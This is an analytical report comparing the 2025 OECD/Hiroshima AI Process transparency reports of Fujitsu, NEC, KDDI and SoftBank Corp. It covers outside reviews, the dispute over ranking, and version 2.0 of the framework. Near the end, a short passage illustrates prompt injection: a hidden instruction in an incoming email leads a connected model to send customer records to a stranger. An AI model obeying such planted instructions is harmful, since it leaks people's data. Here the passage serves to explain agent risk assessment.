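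The company could also have reported the certification it has since obtained under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The certification covers one service, which prepares data to make generative AI more accurate. An independent body checked how the company manages that service.

In April 2026, SoftBank (2026) announced that from June it would offer businesses and local governments cloud services based on Sarashina, a language model built by its subsidiary SB Intuitions. SoftBank's 2025 report did not mention Sarashina.

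## How observers judged the reports against those of other participants

Observers have mostly judged groups of companies, so they have published little about Fujitsu, NEC, KDDI or SoftBank Corp. individually. Bogen and colleagues carried out a detailed outside review of the first cycle but did not score any company. Ema and colleagues drew up a sample ranking but left it out of their paper. The OECD, which runs the reporting framework, does not rate the answers.

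### Telecoms and IT services firms as a group

Bogen and colleagues read the 24 reports published by late November 2025, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some who had designed the reporting framework or worked at AI companies and civil society groups. The survey is weak evidence about the quality of the reports, because the researchers recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack, and about half knew of the framework but not in any detail.

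Bogen and colleagues describe the reports from telecoms operators and IT services firms, the category closest to the four companies, as thorough and methodical. These firms had built AI governance into their existing risk management, including ethics committees, security rules and legal reviews. But they showed "limited engagement with AI-specific challenges", such as the risks of frontier models, the most capable models of their time.

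Bogen and colleagues don't list the members of each group, but KDDI and SoftBank Corp. are telecoms operators, and Fujitsu and NEC sell IT services. The description fits KDDI best, because KDDI's planning checklist and auditors' interviews would suit almost any new product. It fits Fujitsu less well, because Fujitsu's scanner tests language models with prompt attacks, which are specific to AI. NEC and SoftBank Corp. also red-team at least some of their systems.

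The criticism is fairer on frontier risks. Fujitsu has its own language model, and KDDI and SoftBank Corp. have subsidiaries that build models. A company in that position could disclose whether it has tested its model's ability to help someone plan a cyberattack, even if it thinks the model is too weak to be much use. Fujitsu disclosed this for DeepSeek but not for its own model.

Bogen and colleagues found that enterprise technology companies wrote the best reports, which were detailed and technical and described dedicated safety teams, automated testing and ways of evaluating frontier models. Developers of foundation models did less well than one might expect. Some wrote at length about their policies but were vague about how these work in practice, and others gave brief answers with links. The four Japanese companies therefore did not simply fall short of a standard set by the best-known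 AI companies.

Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all filed reports, donate to Brookings, one of the two institutes behind the study. One author had joined Amazon Web Services by the time the study came out. Brookings discloses both facts. The study criticises large developers, but some of these donors are probably in the group it praises most.

Its main criticism applies to almost every participant. Companies, including these four, described red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates or benchmark scores, so outsiders couldn't tell how well the tests worked. Most also failed to separate what they already did from what they planned to do, though Fujitsu, KDDI and SoftBank Corp. did at least make clear that they were not yet using labels or watermarks.

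Bogen and colleagues partly blame the OECD's wording. Many of its questions ask whether a company does something, so the company can answer yes without giving details. For example, SoftBank Corp. answered the question about a programme to detect insider threats by writing "We have one".

### Why page counts say little

The four reports are close to the median length, according to the page counts that Bogen and colleagues published.

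| Report | Pages |
|---|---|
| NEC | 18 |
| Fujitsu | 17 |
| KDDI | 17 |
| SoftBank Corp. | 15 |
| Microsoft | 60 |
| OpenAI | 30 |
| Google | 28 |
| Anthropic | 10 |
| Median of all 24 | 17.5 |

The four companies wrote long reports by Japanese standards. None of the nine Japanese reports is longer than 18 pages, while the median for the seven American reports is 28. Language may partly explain the difference, since Ema and colleagues advise companies to have someone who can check the English translation.

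But a long report is not necessarily a good one. TELUS Digital filed 43 pages, although it marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems. MGOIT, a Romanian firm with fewer than ten employees, filed 22 pages, more than Fujitsu, NEC, KDDI or SoftBank Corp. Some reports, including SoftBank Corp.'s and NEC's, are also longer because they repeat passages.

A short report can also link to a lot of material. Bogen and colleagues found that about a third of the companies relied heavily on links. This saves space, but readers have to search other documents for the answer, and the company can change or delete those pages later.

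### What the OECD concluded

The OECD's September 2025 analysis of the first 20 reports is also mainly about types of company. The ten findings in its summary, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, name no Japanese company. *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*, a notice from the New York business association EACCNY, names Fujitsu and NTT, but only as two of the companies whose reports the OECD analysed.

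The OECD found that companies serving consumers publish model cards or similar documents, while those serving businesses disclose information mainly through contracts. Fujitsu and SoftBank Corp. fit this pattern well, but KDDI, which has millions of consumer customers, answered the question about public documentation with a link to terms of use.

On content provenance, the OECD found that larger firms were testing watermarks and similar tools but that few companies had adopted them. None of the four reported using such tools, so they were behind the leaders but not unusual.

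The OECD was more optimistic about incidents and saw "a greater willingness to share lessons from failures". NEC and Fujitsu showed little sign of this. NEC reports incidents only to the affected customer, and Fujitsu's report contains no example involving AI. The OECD also has an interest in sounding encouraging, because the reporting framework depends on volunteers and the same summary invites more companies to join.

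### What the people who wrote the reports said

In April and May 2025, Ema and colleagues interviewed staff from 11 companies, including all four covered here. The others were NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. Most interviewees had written the answers themselves. They spoke as individuals and on condition of anonymity, so it would be wrong to attribute their views to any particular company. The interviews lasted only 30 to 45 minutes per company, and some sessions included more than one company, which may have made people less frank.

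Interviewees found some questions unclear. They were also unsure how much detail to give, whether to describe particular models or company-wide policies, and whether to answer as developers or users of AI. This uncertainty shows in the reports, where Bogen and colleagues counted 13 organisations that wrote about themselves as a whole, 10 that combined this with details of specific models, and one that wrote mainly about models.

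The companies also had different readers in mind. Ema and colleagues identified five audiences: international bodies, governments, business customers and partners, the general public, and the companies' own staff. They proposed that each company name its main audience at the start of its report.

How an answer should be judged depends partly on who reads it. NEC's reference to "the CVSS value" would make sense to a client's security engineer, but most citizens would have to look it up. Companies also use common words differently. Fujitsu treats ethics and security as part of quality, but SoftBank Corp.'s "quality standards" may not cover them.

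### The dispute over ranking

On 3 June 2025, Ema and colleagues presented their interview findings at a meeting at the University of Tokyo. Most of the interviewees attended, along with government officials and academics. When the researchers showed a set of evaluation criteria and a sample ranking, some participants objected strongly. The meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it, so it's not public whether anyone from the four companies objected.

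Ema and colleagues opposed simple rankings. Companies join voluntarily, and a low rank would give them a reason to leave. A ranking could also ignore differences between industries and cultures. The researchers cited Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it. If a ranking rewarded companies for each practice they mentioned, they would mention more practices, whether or not their systems became safer.

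The OECD reports that participants also objected that ranking could penalise honesty. The answers on incentive programmes show how this might happen. NEC, KDDI and SoftBank Corp. admitted that they had none, while Fujitsu wrote about something else. A careless scorer could give Fujitsu credit for filling the answer box and give the other three nothing, although their answers were more informative.

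There is also a good case for making the reports easier to compare. Bogen and colleagues argue that reporting does little for the reputation of companies with strong practices if outsiders can't see that those practices are stronger. Customers also need to compare companies when choosing a supplier. The researchers add that some companies may resist comparison because it would expose their gaps, which is a reason to treat the objections in Tokyo with some caution.

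The arguments against ranking are much stronger against a single overall score than against comparing answers to the same question. A hospital buying a chatbot needs to know which suppliers red-team their models, but not whether NEC is "better" than KDDI overall. Bogen and colleagues propose changes that don't require ranking companies. They suggest filters that would let readers sort reports by topic, company size and type of organisation, and they want more questions with fixed options and more numbers.

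### Seven questions applied to the four reports

In January 2026, Bogen and colleagues proposed seven questions that a good answer on risk could address. The four companies had published their reports in April 2025, so they could not have written them with these questions in mind. Bogen and colleagues did not apply the questions to individual companies, so the table is an unofficial reading of the reports.

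| What a good answer explains | Clearest answer | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| How the company prioritises risks | SoftBank Corp., with four risk levels | How SoftBank Corp. combines its two axes; comparable levels at the other three |
| Which harms it covers, both everyday and frontier | KDDI, whose subsidiary uses a published list of harms | Much discussion of frontier risks |
| Whether safety teams are independent of product teams and commercial pressure | NEC, which uses testers from outside the project | Clear independence from the company or its group |
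| Who makes decisions when the risk is high | SoftBank Corp., where executives join the review | What would make NEC or KDDI stop a project |
| When checks happen and who is responsible | SoftBank Corp., from planning until after release | Details of KDDI's tests after the planning stage |
| How the board oversees AI risk | Fujitsu, whose board receives a summary from the ethics committee's meetings | What the board does with the summary |
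| What the company does beyond legal requirements | SoftBank Corp., which uses EU risk categories for projects in Japan | A clear line between legal duties and voluntary steps |

SoftBank Corp. does best on this reading, giving the clearest answer to four of the seven questions. NEC gets little credit for its detailed security checks because the questions are mostly about how a company makes decisions. A ranking by frequency of security reviews would have put NEC first. This supports the objection that a ranking depends heavily on what the scorer chooses to ask.

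Some of the judgements could also have gone either way. In Fujitsu's AI Ethics Check, the business development staff who want the sale take part in the review, but must persuade colleagues who have less to gain from the sale. Readers might disagree about whether this shows a lack of independence or is a reasonable safeguard.

The question about legal requirements is easy for Japanese companies to answer, because almost any review aimed specifically at AI went beyond what Japanese AI law required. Japan did not enact its AI law until 28 May 2025, after all four companies had reported, though privacy and copyright law already applied.

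A company could answer all seven questions well without publishing any test results. Bogen and colleagues recommend adding quantitative measures separately. These may matter more than the answers to someone choosing a model, because a clear account of who approved a chatbot doesn't show how often it leaks personal data.

### What version 2.0 changed

The OECD has since addressed some of the criticism. Version 2.0 of the reporting framework, launched on 28 May 2026, has separate questions for organisations that develop models, build applications or deploy AI, so companies no longer have to guess which role to answer for. The OECD (2026) listed more than 50 organisations that had pledged to use the new form, including Fujitsu, NEC, KDDI and SoftBank. SoftBank had not used it by the end of November, but it can still be included in the OECD's next analysis if it submits a report by 15 January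 2027.

The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* (November 2026) points out that the new mix of tick-boxes and free text lets readers count how many companies report a practice and then check how each describes it. The new format also makes it easier for the OECD to show where companies have gaps.

The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* (December 2026) gives early results on AI agents, which are systems that can carry out tasks, such as searching files or sending emails, with limited human involvement. Of the 31 organisations that reported between June and September, 26 build or deploy agents. Twenty of the 26 have specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, but only eight describe assessing the whole system, including the tools, data and other software that an agent can use.

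The difference matters because a model that is safe in a chat window can do harm once it has access to other systems. If a company connects a model to its email and customer database, a hidden instruction in an incoming message might lead the model to send customer records to a stranger. Testing the model alone could miss this, because the danger depends on which systems the model can access.

Fujitsu, NEC and KDDI are among the 31, but these totals don't show whether any of them is among the eight. The OECD now asks directly about a problem specific to AI, which should make it harder for a company to rely on a description of its general risk management.

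Version 2.0 also overlaps with binding European rules. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, compared the new questions with the EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose AI. It found that 80% of the questions relate to matters the EU rules cover, according to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks* (September 2026). Of those, 58% align strongly or partly with the rules, which is a little under half of all the questions. A Japanese company that already complies with the EU rules could therefore reuse some of its evidence, but it would still need to answer much of the form separately.

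Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unmitigated?* that the OECD does not ask companies which AI risks they face or which safeguard addresses which risk, so a company could describe its risk management process without naming any risks. KDDI, for example, repeatedly cited its checklist in its 2025 answers, but a reader can't tell which item is meant to prevent which harm.

The same researchers studied public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies, not including Fujitsu, NEC, KDDI or SoftBank Corp., and found that 32 of the top 100 did not publicly acknowledge any AI risks. The four Japanese companies were more open than those 32, so they look less transparent when compared only with other participants in the Hiroshima AI Process than when compared with large companies generally.

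In June 2025, CAIDP welcomed the first reports as a step towards accountability but urged the G7 to turn the principles of the Hiroshima AI Process into enforceable law. Version 2.0 of the reporting form does not meet that demand, because reporting is still voluntary.
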